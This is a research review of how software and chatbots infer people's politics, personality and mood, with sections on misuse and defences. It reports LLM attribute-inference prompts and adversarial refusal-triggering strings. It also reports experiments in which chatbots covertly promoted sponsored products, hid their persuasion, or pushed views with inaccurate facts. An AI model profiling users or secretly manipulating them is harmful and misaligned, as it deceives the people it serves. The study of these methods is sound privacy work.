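Given the faces of one liberal and one conservative American from a dating website, a model identified which was which 72% of the time. People manage about 55% on similar tasks, and a model that used answers to a 100-question personality test reached 66%. After training on American dating profiles, the face model scored 68% in Canada and 67% in the UK.

These percentages are AUCs, like the 85% for Facebook likes. On the same bell-curve assumption, ranking 72% of pairs correctly corresponds to classifying about 66% of individuals correctly. Kosinski also excluded everyone who chose neither side. On the dating website, this removed about half of the users, including 17% who called themselves centrists and 26% who said they didn't know.

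Anyone using the method on strangers would have no way to exclude people who are neither liberal nor conservative. Suppose the model correctly labels 66% of liberals and conservatives and splits everyone else evenly between the two labels. About 35% of the people it labels conservative would then describe themselves that way, compared with 27% of all users, so the label would be nearly useless for judging one person.

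Many scholars doubt that the face itself reveals political leanings. In the United States, older people, men and white people are more likely to be conservative, and a photograph shows all three traits. When Kosinski repeated the test using only pairs of the same age, gender and ethnicity, accuracy fell by an average of just 3.5 percentage points. People also choose how to pose, whether to smile and whether to grow a beard. Kosinski found that head angle, expression, glasses and facial hair together predicted politics with 59% accuracy, compared with 73% for the full model on the same Facebook pictures. But software had estimated these features, and he concedes that more features, measured better, might explain the whole effect.

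Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang (2024) tried to remove such cues in a laboratory study, *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images*. They used photographs of 591 people, most of them young and liberal, recruited at a private American university. The participants wore identical black T-shirts, removed jewellery and make-up, shaved off any facial hair, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. The researchers also statistically removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity from the political scores.

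The model's predictions still correlated with the participants' politics at 0.22, compared with the equivalent of 0.38 for the profile pictures in the 2021 study. This corresponds to a drop from 72% to about 63% in the share of liberal-conservative pairs classified correctly. Some of the drop may be due to the much smaller number of training photographs, so it doesn't show exactly how much pose and grooming had contributed.

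The laboratory model's predictions from official portraits of 3,401 politicians had a correlation of 0.13 with the politicians' actual orientation, equivalent to correctly telling the liberal from the conservative in about 57% of pairs. For British politicians, the correlation was 0.08.

The paper also reports that people could judge political leanings from the laboratory photographs about as well as the algorithm, with a correlation of 0.21. This result is weak, since it comes from averaging the opinions of 11 raters on 145 photographs. The correlation for a single rater was only 0.02, and with 13 raters on fewer photographs it was also 0.02.

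Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang suggest several ways stable facial features could be related to politics. Other people may treat someone differently because of her face, and their treatment may shape her views. Genes or hormones could affect both. Habits such as diet and drinking also leave marks on the face. The study didn't test any of these explanations. It found only one clear difference in features, with liberals tending to have slightly smaller lower faces. The control for ethnicity was crude, since it only distinguished "Caucasian" from everyone else. The results were similar among the Caucasian participants alone, but that category includes people of many ancestries.

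The critics are probably right about profile pictures. Kosinski himself told PsyPost that much of the signal in them likely comes from self-presentation and other choices. The laboratory study is reasonable evidence that some signal remains when those choices are removed, but a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in political views. The researchers point out that job interviews predict job performance about equally well, though this may mostly show that interviews are weak predictors too.

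Kosinski replies that the source of the signal hardly matters for privacy, because people can't keep adjusting their expression and head angle to hide their politics. This is convincing for profile pictures, which anyone can download, but less so for passport photographs. Those have a fixed pose and a neutral expression, which makes them more like the laboratory pictures, so they probably reveal less.

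### Brain scans

In *Functional connectivity signatures of political ideology*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2022) tried to predict people's political leanings from brain scans. They used fMRI recordings of 174 young adults in Ohio, who each spent an hour and a half in the scanner resting and doing eight tasks with no political content, such as remembering faces or pressing a button to win money. For each task, the researchers calculated how closely the activity of 268 brain regions rose and fell together, a pattern known as functional connectivity. A neural network then used these patterns to predict where each person stood on a six-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

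The researchers fed these predictions into a second model to distinguish liberals from conservatives. The four best tasks gave AUCs between 0.625 and 0.674, while asking participants how conservative their parents were gave 0.726. Yang, Wilson and colleagues describe the two approaches as statistically indistinguishable and conclude that scans are at least as informative as parents' politics. That conclusion is too generous, because only 49 of the participants were conservative, and with so few people a real difference could easily go undetected.

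Combining the scans with all the survey answers, which covered parents' politics, age, education, income and home town, raised the AUC to 0.835. This suggests that scans may improve the prediction. But the survey answers alone also did better than parents' politics alone, so the scans don't account for the whole increase from 0.726. The most striking result, a correlation of 0.75 between one task and extreme political views, is based on 28 people, only four of them very conservative.

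Earlier scores were far higher. In *Nonpolitical Images Evoke Neural Predictors of Political Ideology*, Ahn, Kishida and colleagues (2014) studied people's brain responses to pictures, and Yang, Wilson and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.981 for research using emotional images of this kind. The methods differ, so the later study doesn't refute that figure. But "conservative" is a loosely defined label, and almost perfect prediction of it would need to be confirmed on a large group of new people before anyone relied on it.

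For now, a scanner is a poor way to find out how someone votes, partly because the person has to lie still for an hour and a half. Facebook likes gave an AUC of 0.85 in 2013 without a scan, though the samples aren't directly comparable.

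## What can chatbots infer about the people who use them?

A person's chat history can cover much more of her life than her forum comments do. In one week she may ask a chatbot about a rash, a quarrel with her sister and a job application, and the company that runs the chatbot can connect all three.

### Guessing attributes from text

The basic method is called an attribute inference attack. Staab and colleagues demonstrated it with LLMs in 2024, and later studies use their prompts. The profiler pastes someone's text into a fixed set of instructions for guessing attributes such as age, income or place of birth. One version, in *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026), begins "Let's play an inference game" and has the model give each guess with its reasons and a certainty score, where 5 means that the text contains clear evidence.

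Most of the clues are indirect. Suppose a woman writes that she needs snow tyres by October and that her daughter starts school next year. She has not stated her country or age, but the first remark rules out most warm places and the second makes 35 a better guess than 65.

In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on synthetic comments from Staab and colleagues. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%, compared with 54% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The two stronger models scored almost the same on a second synthetic collection as on the first. Newer models have since overtaken both, and the best models of late 2026 may well do better. But a newer model isn't always better at this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro is newer than GPT-4o and scored slightly lower. *On the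 Privacy of LLMs* (Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depends on the model and how it was trained.

These averages combine attributes that are easy to infer with ones that are hard. A larger Llama 2 model got place of birth right 84% of the time but age only 36%. The comments may also be easier to draw inferences from than real ones, because anyone generating a comment to fit a profile has a reason to include clues.

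Newer systems also guess at mental states, such as whether someone resents her manager or is losing interest in her job. These guesses are much harder to check than guesses about age or birthplace, which have definite answers.

### General user models

A general user model is a running list of statements about a person, which software infers from her activity on a computer. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built one that accepts anything an LLM can read, including emails and screenshots. It works in three steps:

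1. The LLM proposes statements about the user, each with its reasoning, a confidence from 1 to 10 and a score for how quickly the statement will go out of date.
2. A search finds older statements on the same subject.
3. The LLM compares old and new statements and rewrites them, raising or lowering the confidence.

In one example, the system recorded with confidence 6 that the user sometimes looked at ice cream recipes while writing. It then recorded, also with confidence 6, that he had sent such recipes to a colleague during a meeting. It revised this to say that he "is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10. The system had turned two observations of behaviour into a claim about his attention, and assigned it a higher confidence even though it went further than either observation.

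To test the system, 18 people each fed it their last 200 emails and judged a sample of its statements. They rated 76% as correct, including all of those with the highest confidence. A version that didn't retrieve or revise old statements scored 74%, so those steps made little difference to accuracy.

Revision was also supposed to make the confidence scores more trustworthy. Shaikh and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct statement, 0 for an incorrect one), so lower is better. The full system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that revised statements without searching for relevant older ones. Attaching a confidence of 76% to every statement would have scored about 0.18, nearly as good as the full system. The full system's confidence scores were mostly too low, which is a safer error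 than overconfidence but still makes them less informative.

The 76% is also hard to interpret because some statements were true of almost everyone. One said that a participant was "aware of the risks associated with investing, including the possible loss of money". Others were more specific, such as that a participant was annoyed by notifications from the website Academia.edu. Participants may also have judged the statements generously, because people tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves. One serious error came from a phishing email, which the system treated as evidence of the recipient's own interests. Anyone who can email a person can therefore affect what such a system infers about her.

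### Predicting the next action

Software that can predict what people will do next might also reveal what they intend. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) tried to predict people's actions using 1.9 million screenshots from the phones of 20 people, taken over four weeks in 2021. An AI model turned the screenshots into about 360,000 short descriptions of actions. The researchers then trained a separate predictor, called LongNAP, on each person's first two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week.

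LongNAP reads a person's last 16 actions, looks up its earlier notes about the person and predicts the next eight actions. An action lasted about 15 seconds on average, so eight actions cover roughly two minutes of phone use. Another LLM scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person did.

LongNAP's average score was 0.38, compared with 0.27 for Gemini 3.0 Flash when it was given relevant examples from the person's past. Only 17% of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, the level at which the main actions are right but some details or their order may be wrong. The share rose to 26% in the tenth of cases where LongNAP's repeated attempts agreed most closely. LongNAP's average score was only about 0.26 for people whose data it had not trained on.

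Picking the right sequence from thousands of possibilities 17% of the time is still impressive. However, the LLM that scored the predictions had also supplied the training signal, so LongNAP may have learned to produce whatever that LLM scores highly. Two of the researchers compared outputs themselves and also preferred LongNAP's, which makes this less of a worry. A more basic problem is that the researchers compared LongNAP only with other AI models, not with the simple rule that people carry on doing what they are already doing.

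Even good predictions wouldn't necessarily reveal intentions. Someone who always checks Instagram after closing her banking app is predictable whether or not she plans to. If she has secretly decided to resign, her phone may show no sign of it until she starts writing the letter.

### The estimate inside the chatbot

General user models store their conclusions in plain language. An ordinary chatbot may also form an estimate of its user in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. Researchers look for such estimates with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict an attribute of the user from the activations.

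Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes on a Llama 2 chatbot. Because they lacked real conversations with labelled users, they had LLMs play users of different ages, genders, education levels and social classes. The probes identified these attributes almost perfectly. But Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, later trained classifiers on nothing but the words and letter sequences in the same conversations, and they did about as well:

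| Attribute | Probe of the chatbot's activations | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% |
| Education | 96% | 97% |
| Social class | 97% | 96% |

The probes' accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot had inferred who it was talking to. Any record of the words would have been enough for the probes to predict the labels, especially since LLMs had written the conversations to fit those labels.

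Chen and colleagues got better evidence by changing the activations and observing how the chatbot's answers changed. They pushed the activations towards one value of an attribute, such as "high social class", and then towards the opposite value. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values for at least 93% of test questions. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the unmodified chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its estimate of the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user would have no way of knowing that this answer depended on an estimate of her social class.

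This shows that such an estimate can affect answers, but a strong artificial change to the estimate may affect them more than the chatbot's own estimate normally does. Outside the laboratory, ChatGPT's answers shifted with opinions that invented users had expressed in earlier sessions (see the previous section).

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three newer open models, using real conversations and prompts written to get around safety rules. They asked each model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user. Then they compressed the model's activations into 128 numbers and inserted these into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted the compression until the second copy gave the same answers as the first.

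Editing the 128 numbers changed the model's answers about the user far more reliably than editing the raw activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed 78% of answers to the intended value, compared with 21% for the usual method and 13% for a random change. But the edits also changed answers about the other 12 attributes 37% of the time on average. They affected ordinary output too, such as film recommendations, and changing the user's apparent intentions could change whether the model refused a request.

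Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on artificial cues may not work on real conversations. They trained probes on prompts with planted hints about the user, as in *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on text with explicit cues but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. All these scores measure only how well a probe recovers the model's inferences about the user, which may be wrong.

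Outsiders may be able to learn what a model has concluded about a user without any access to the model. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an AI agent's choices on a user's behalf can reveal what it has stored about her. For example, if the agent only asks hotels about their cheapest rooms, the hotels can guess her budget.

### Personality, mood and mental health

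Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). An LLM can score these from a prompt, just as it guesses age or income. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) gives the model 20 conversations on topics chosen to bring out the traits and asks for a score from 0 to 120 for each trait. The openness score includes "liberalism", meaning a readiness to challenge authority, so it partly overlaps with a political score. Ordinary chats are less suited to this kind of scoring because their topics aren't chosen to reveal personality.

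Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, found that two OpenAI models inferred traits better when they first filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire on the speaker's behalf and then calculated the traits from the answers. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, was also more sensitive to differences in neuroticism and conscientiousness among people with symptoms of depression. This is a difference between groups, so it doesn't show how often a model would recognise depression in an individual.

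The base rate is a problem here too. If 5% of a chatbot's users are depressed, and a detector flags 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else, only about 17% of the people it flags are depressed. That might be acceptable if the chatbot just suggests talking to a doctor, but not if an insurer sees the result.

The most relevant evidence on mood comes from posts and monologues rather than chats, and LLMs' inferences from those texts only partly matched people's own reports (see the first and fourth sections). Chatbot users may reveal more because they often explain their problems at length, but they also ask on behalf of friends, write fiction and paste in other people's messages.

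### What users think of the inferences

Monteiro and colleagues adapted the general user model to ChatGPT histories and showed 18 regular users what it inferred about them. Participants rated 215 inferences, normally 12 each. Participants chose half of the inferences because they stood out, and the software added those it ranked as most sensitive. Participants rated 77% as accurate, but because of this selection, we can't use that figure to estimate the system's overall accuracy.

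Overall, participants were more curious than upset. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and one participant compared the results to a journal. Still, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman said, "Oh, my God, it knows," when she read that she might be socially isolated. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for the 23 inferences participants found both intrusive and surprising.

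Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they considered accurate, as well as 22 that they considered inaccurate. Some of the mistakes occurred because the software treated the content of a task as information about the user. For instance, when someone pasted in a job advertisement, the software recorded details from it as facts about that person.

Participants' comfort depended heavily on who would use the inferences. It averaged 3.75 for the chatbot company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on a user's behalf. Participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company but not with the others. About half found outside tools too abstract to distinguish from advertisers, so the lowest figure may partly reflect confusion.

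A sample of 18 can show that such reactions exist and what reasons people give for them, but not how common they are. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 18 would be compatible with about 52% to 94% of the population. These participants were instead Americans who tended to be young and familiar with AI, and most used LLMs every day. The difference between their ratings of use by the chatbot company and use by advertisers is more dependable because the same people rated both, but people who distrust chatbots enough to avoid them might not accept either use.

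### Defences

Removing names, places and other identifiers before posting, the simplest defence, does little to prevent inference. GPT-4 was still 56% accurate on the synthetic comments after a Microsoft tool had masked identifiers in them.

Rewriting works better. Yan and colleagues have one LLM explain how it would guess an attribute, and another rewrite the words that revealed it. After GPT-4o rewrote the comments, its own accuracy at guessing attributes fell from 71% to 27%, and Gemini's fell from 68% to 24%. An older rewriting method did about equally well on these comments, at 26% for both models, but the new method was clearly better on the second collection. An LLM judge scored the new method's rewrites between 81% and 87% for keeping the meaning, reading well and not inventing anything, so the protection comes with a modest loss of quality.

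How much rewriting helps depends on the attribute. These are the results for the larger Llama 2 model:

| Attribute | Original text | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

After rewriting, gender could still be inferred with 53% accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time if the two answers were equally common, so rewriting removed nearly all the useful evidence, although Yan and colleagues regard the 53% as a weakness of the method. Income is a better example of information that survives rewriting.

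Rewriting suits public posts better than chats, because a chatbot often needs the revealing details. Someone who wants help with a sick-leave note, for example, can't leave out that she is ill. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) tests a compromise in which the user's profile stays on her device. A large model on the company's server drafts an answer without seeing the profile, and a model on the device adapts it. An attacker who saw what the server saw guessed the user's attributes correctly 58.5% of the time, compared with 100% when the server had the whole profile. An attacker who saw only the query was right 55% of the time, so hiding the profile can't lower the risk much further.

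Models could also refuse to make such guesses. Safety training doesn't usually lead them to refuse, because the prompts look harmless and rely on the same reasoning that makes a model useful. Yan and colleagues trigger refusals by adding a short string of text to the end of a post. They find the string by changing it at random until a model refuses. This cut the accuracy of four open models to between 0 and 6.5%, but an attacker who guessed at random after each refusal would still be right 13 to 18% of the time.

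The added string barely changes a post's meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity, but a suspicious attacker could delete it. Finding a suitable string also requires access to a model's output probabilities, so the researchers couldn't apply the method directly to GPT-4o or Gemini. Training a commercial chatbot to refuse wouldn't stop anyone from running an open model instead, and it could make the chatbot less helpful to users who want advice that fits their circumstances.

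The remaining option is to let people see and correct what a system has inferred. Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimate of the user's age, gender, education and social class and lets the user change it. The general user model also lets users edit or delete its statements about them. These controls needn't make a system less useful, because they can fix mistakes that would make its answers worse, although deleting a correct statement may make the answers less personal. They offer less protection against the company itself, which can draw a deleted inference again if it keeps the original messages.

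## Who could misuse these inferences, and what has already happened?

Inferring what someone thinks or feels can harm her in three ways. A correct inference may expose something she had kept to herself, such as a plan to resign. If the inference is wrong, others may attribute to her a thought or feeling she never had and treat her accordingly. If she believes that software is inferring her thoughts or feelings, she may censor herself by avoiding certain subjects or hiding her reactions.

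Only exposure requires accurate software. Wrong attribution becomes more common as accuracy falls, as long as someone in authority still acts on the results. Self-censorship depends on what people believe about the software, so even a device that measures nothing could cause it. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects lost readers after the press revealed mass surveillance by American intelligence in June 2013. Those readers had no reason to think anyone had correctly guessed their motives.

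### Employers and schools

Employers mostly want to know whether workers are tired, distracted or upset. How accurate the software must be depends on how they use the results. An alarm for drowsy train drivers can be useful even if many of its warnings are false. But a record that affects pay or dismissal has to be right about each individual, and no emotion detector tested so far is nearly accurate enough for that.

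In 2018, the South China Morning Post reported that several Chinese companies had put EEG sensors in workers' caps. The software was supposed to detect anxiety, depression and anger, so that managers could change the pace of work or move someone to another job. One power company credited the programme with about 2 billion yuan in extra profit. A company's estimate of its own profits is very weak evidence that the caps detected emotions. Even a real gain could have come from workers trying harder because they knew someone was monitoring them.

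A year later, the Wall Street Journal showed pupils at a Chinese primary school wearing EEG headbands made by the company BrainCo. A coloured light on each child's forehead indicated how well she was concentrating, and teachers and parents received the scores. The local education authority halted the trial after a public outcry. A loose electrode or fidgeting could lower a child's score, and her parents might punish her for it. Even if the headbands were perfectly accurate, children would learn from wearing them that they must not let their minds wander in class.

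### Police and border agencies

Police and border guards want to know who is lying. Brain tests have already contributed to murder convictions in India (see the third section), but a webcam is much easier to use on millions of travellers. The European Union spent about 4.5 million euros on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 and included an automatic lie detector. Before a trip, travellers used their own computers to answer questions from an animated policeman, while software called Silent Talker looked for tiny facial movements that supposedly accompany the stress and effort of lying. A border guard later saw a score.

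A journalist tested a lie detector for travelers at the Serbian-Hungarian border for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019). She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classified four of her answers as lies. The guard told her that the system recommended further checks, though he didn't carry them out. She saw her results only after filing a request under data protection law.

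Her four false alarms are about what the developers' own figures imply. *Borderline decisions* (Minkin and Brandner, 2024) lists accuracies of 63 to 70% in one early study and 74.6% in a later one. If the software is wrong about a quarter of honest answers, an honest traveller should expect four errors in 16 questions. The two studies tested only 39 and 30 people, most of them European men, although the system was meant for people from outside the EU.

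Screening travellers would require far better accuracy. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 is lying about something that matters, and the software correctly classifies 75% of both liars and honest people. Out of 100,000 travellers, it would flag 75 liars and 24,975 honest people, so 99.7% of those flagged would be honest. For even half of those flagged to be liars, the software could flag only about one honest traveller in 1,300.

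Developers usually reply that a human makes the final decision, but that helps only if the guard knows how weak the score is as evidence. Minkin and Brandner cite research in which trained parole officers detected lies 76.7% of the time, slightly better than the software, so a skilled guard might do worse by deferring to the software.

The EU tested iBorderCtrl, a border-control system with a lie-detection component, on volunteers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece. The project's official summary, CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, mentions "promising results" but gives no accuracy figures. The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes lie detection as one of several components the project studied. However, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), the company leading the project had also presented its results to Frontex, the EU's border agency. Patrick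 Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents. His *iBorderCtrl* reports that the European Court of Justice refused full access in September 2023 but held that not everything about such a project counts as a trade secret.

### Governments looking for dissent

An authoritarian government may want to identify its opponents before they act. In 2021, the BBC interviewed a software engineer who said he had installed emotion-recognition cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. He said police tested the system on Uyghurs, and that its output included a chart of how negative or anxious a person seemed. The account depends heavily on one anonymous source and included no accuracy figures.

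A person detained by the police is likely to be anxious whether or not she has done anything wrong. Even if a camera detected her anxiety perfectly, its output would not be evidence of guilt, but the police could still treat it as a reason to hold her.

Software that analyzes posts could cover many more people. Suppose a government had a detector that correctly classified 72% of dissidents and 72% of everyone else, roughly how well Lee and colleagues could tell Republicans from Democrats by their less political Reddit comments. Among a million people, 10,000 of them dissidents, it would flag 7,200 dissidents and 277,200 others.

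Such a list would be useless to a court that cared about innocence, but a security service could use it to decide whose messages to read next, because dissidents are two and a half times as common on the list as in the population. Other people suffer most of the harm from the service's mistakes. Once people know that commenting on religion or music may put them on a list, many will stop.

### Insurers and lenders

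Insurers and lenders might look for depression, recklessness or dishonesty to predict claims and missed payments. They can profit from these inferences even if most of the people flagged are flagged wrongly. If depressed people cost an insurer more, it could gain by charging a higher premium to everyone a depression detector flags. With the detector in the previous section's example, 83% of the people charged more would not be depressed.

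The nearest documented case in Britain dates from 2016, when the car insurer Admiral planned to offer young drivers discounts based partly on their Facebook posts. It would have treated short, specific sentences as a sign of conscientiousness and frequent exclamation marks as a sign of overconfidence. Facebook blocked the plan just before its launch, so nobody learned whether it would have predicted accidents. In China, the financial company Ping An has said it films loan applicants and looks for signs of lying in their faces. Any lender doing this faces the same problem as iBorderCtrl, but the applicant stands to lose a loan rather than a place in the border queue.

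### What headset companies allow themselves to do

Employers and insurers wouldn't need their own sensors if they could get recordings from the companies that sell headsets. CFG's *Promise and peril* counts 153 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, up from 41 in 2014. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies and user agreements of 30 of them for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of the brain. It concluded that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits.

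| Policy | Companies, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Mentions neural data explicitly | 13 |
| Lets users withdraw consent, at least sometimes | 16 |
| Gives users a right to delete data | 14 |
| Mentions encryption | 6 |
| Promises to tell customers about a security breach | 5 |

Some of the review's headline figures include companies whose policies don't clearly permit the practice being counted. It says that 29 companies can share data with third parties, but only 20 said so in their policies, while nine were unclear. On selling data, two companies implied that they did it, four said they didn't and 24 said nothing. The review can't show that any of the 24 sold a recording, though it's reasonable to worry about a company that doesn't promise not to. Genser and colleagues say that they examined documents, not conduct. Later accounts can omit this caution. In a *JAMA Neurology* article, Pauzauskie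 (2024) wrote that the 29 companies "have access" to neural data, leaving out the review's "appear to".

Today's headset recordings reveal little about specific thoughts. Storing the recordings is part of the risk, because a company could run a better decoder on them years after the customer stopped wearing the device. Only 19 of the 30 companies discussed how long they keep data.

No later audit of similar breadth seems to exist, so it is unclear how many companies have changed their policies. Enforcement is also rare. The clearest case predates the review. In August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered the headset company Emotiv to delete a customer's brain data, according to Cooley's *Unlocking Neural Privacy*.

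### Advertising based on chats

Advertisers want to know what a person is likely to buy and when. They can profit even when most of their guesses are wrong (see the first section). Chatbots give them a new source of evidence, which two of the largest companies now use.

Meta (2025) announced that in most regions, from 16 December 2025, it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads and posts they see. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for boots. Meta says it doesn't use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive topics to show ads. Users can adjust their ad preferences but can't opt out of the practice, according to TechRadar's *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see*. In EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), 36 organisations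 asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate and suspend the plan.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had expanded the test to countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads appear below answers for adults on the free plan and the cheaper "Go" plan. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses ads using the current conversation and, if personalisation is on, may also use past chats and stored memories. Users can turn personalisation off. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats, that ads don't influence answers and that no ads appear near conversations about health, mental health or politics.

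Excluding sensitive topics doesn't prevent sensitive inferences. A user may never mention politics but ask about hunting rifles and church picnics. If the ad system learns which ads similar users click on, it could treat conservatives and liberals differently without labelling anyone as either. Neither company has publicly described its system in enough detail to tell whether this happens.

Keeping ads separate from answers matters more. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what could happen if a company combined them. The researchers had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

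| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would give 20%, so placing the books first had little effect, while active persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with search. The labels made no statistically significant difference. A free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may resist more when choosing a mortgage. The experiment also didn't compare a chatbot that had information about the customer with one that didn't, so it is better evidence that a biased adviser can sway people than that profiling can.

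### Cambridge Analytica

Political campaigns want to know whom they can persuade and with what message. Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm, sold personality profiles for this purpose. It obtained Facebook data through a quiz app that collected information about both its users and their friends. The data covered up to 87 million people, most of whom had never agreed to its collection. The scandal became public in 2018.

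Cambridge Analytica advertised thousands of data points on every American adult and worked for the presidential campaigns of Ted Cruz and Donald Trump. But its executives admitted to the New York Times in 2017 that they hadn't used personality profiles for Trump. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reported in 2020 that the firm's predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in its training data, and that some of the firm's staff had doubted them.

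Cambridge Analytica sold personality targeting and at least partly built it, but nobody has shown that the targeting changed an election. Whether or not it did, people lost control of the data the company took from them.

### How much does knowing the target help?

Knowing a person's mind can help a persuader only if a message tailored to her works better than a good message for everyone. Many studies don't test this directly. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) is often cited as evidence that targeting is powerful. In its debates, which involved 820 people, GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.7% relative to human debaters. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 26.3% to 161.4%. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.3% relative to human debaters, which could have been chance.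 The experiment therefore leaves it unclear how much of the gap between the two results came from personalisation.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI-written ads with human-written ones. Participants liked both about equally when the ads were tailored to personality. When the ads used general appeals, such as expert authority or popularity, participants preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time.

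The best direct comparison is much larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways:

- They put the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it in the prompt.
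- They trained models on earlier conversations together with information about the participants, such as age, gender and party.
- They trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person.

On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence added 2.29 points to the 8.34 points achieved by simply telling it to be persuasive. (The facts were often wrong. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.)

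These participants had told the researchers their views. A campaign that inferred people's views would get some of them wrong, which can be worse than knowing nothing. In two experiments on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, while correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the two. If correct tailoring raised an extra dollar per person and incorrect tailoring lost a dollar, tailoring would gain an average of 50 cents per person when inferences were 75% accurate, but only 20 cents when they were 60% accurate.

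Bodily signals might be useful in a way that demographic facts can't be, because they change during a conversation. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset. Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it secretly received their heart rate and pupil size. Across all the conversations, including those after the researchers disclosed the sensing, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

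This doesn't show that the chatbot read their emotions. When the researchers removed the signals, they also removed the chatbot's instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Either the signals or the instructions made it ask fewer questions, and this more assertive style may explain the difference. Giving it another person's heartbeat under the same instructions would help settle the question.

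### Small effects on many people

Another weakness of most persuasion experiments is that researchers pay people to sit through the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service, let 3,160 people get used to it for four weeks, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

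After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The hidden persuasion had few chances to work, because 40% of the targeted users never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create openings. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their opinions would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

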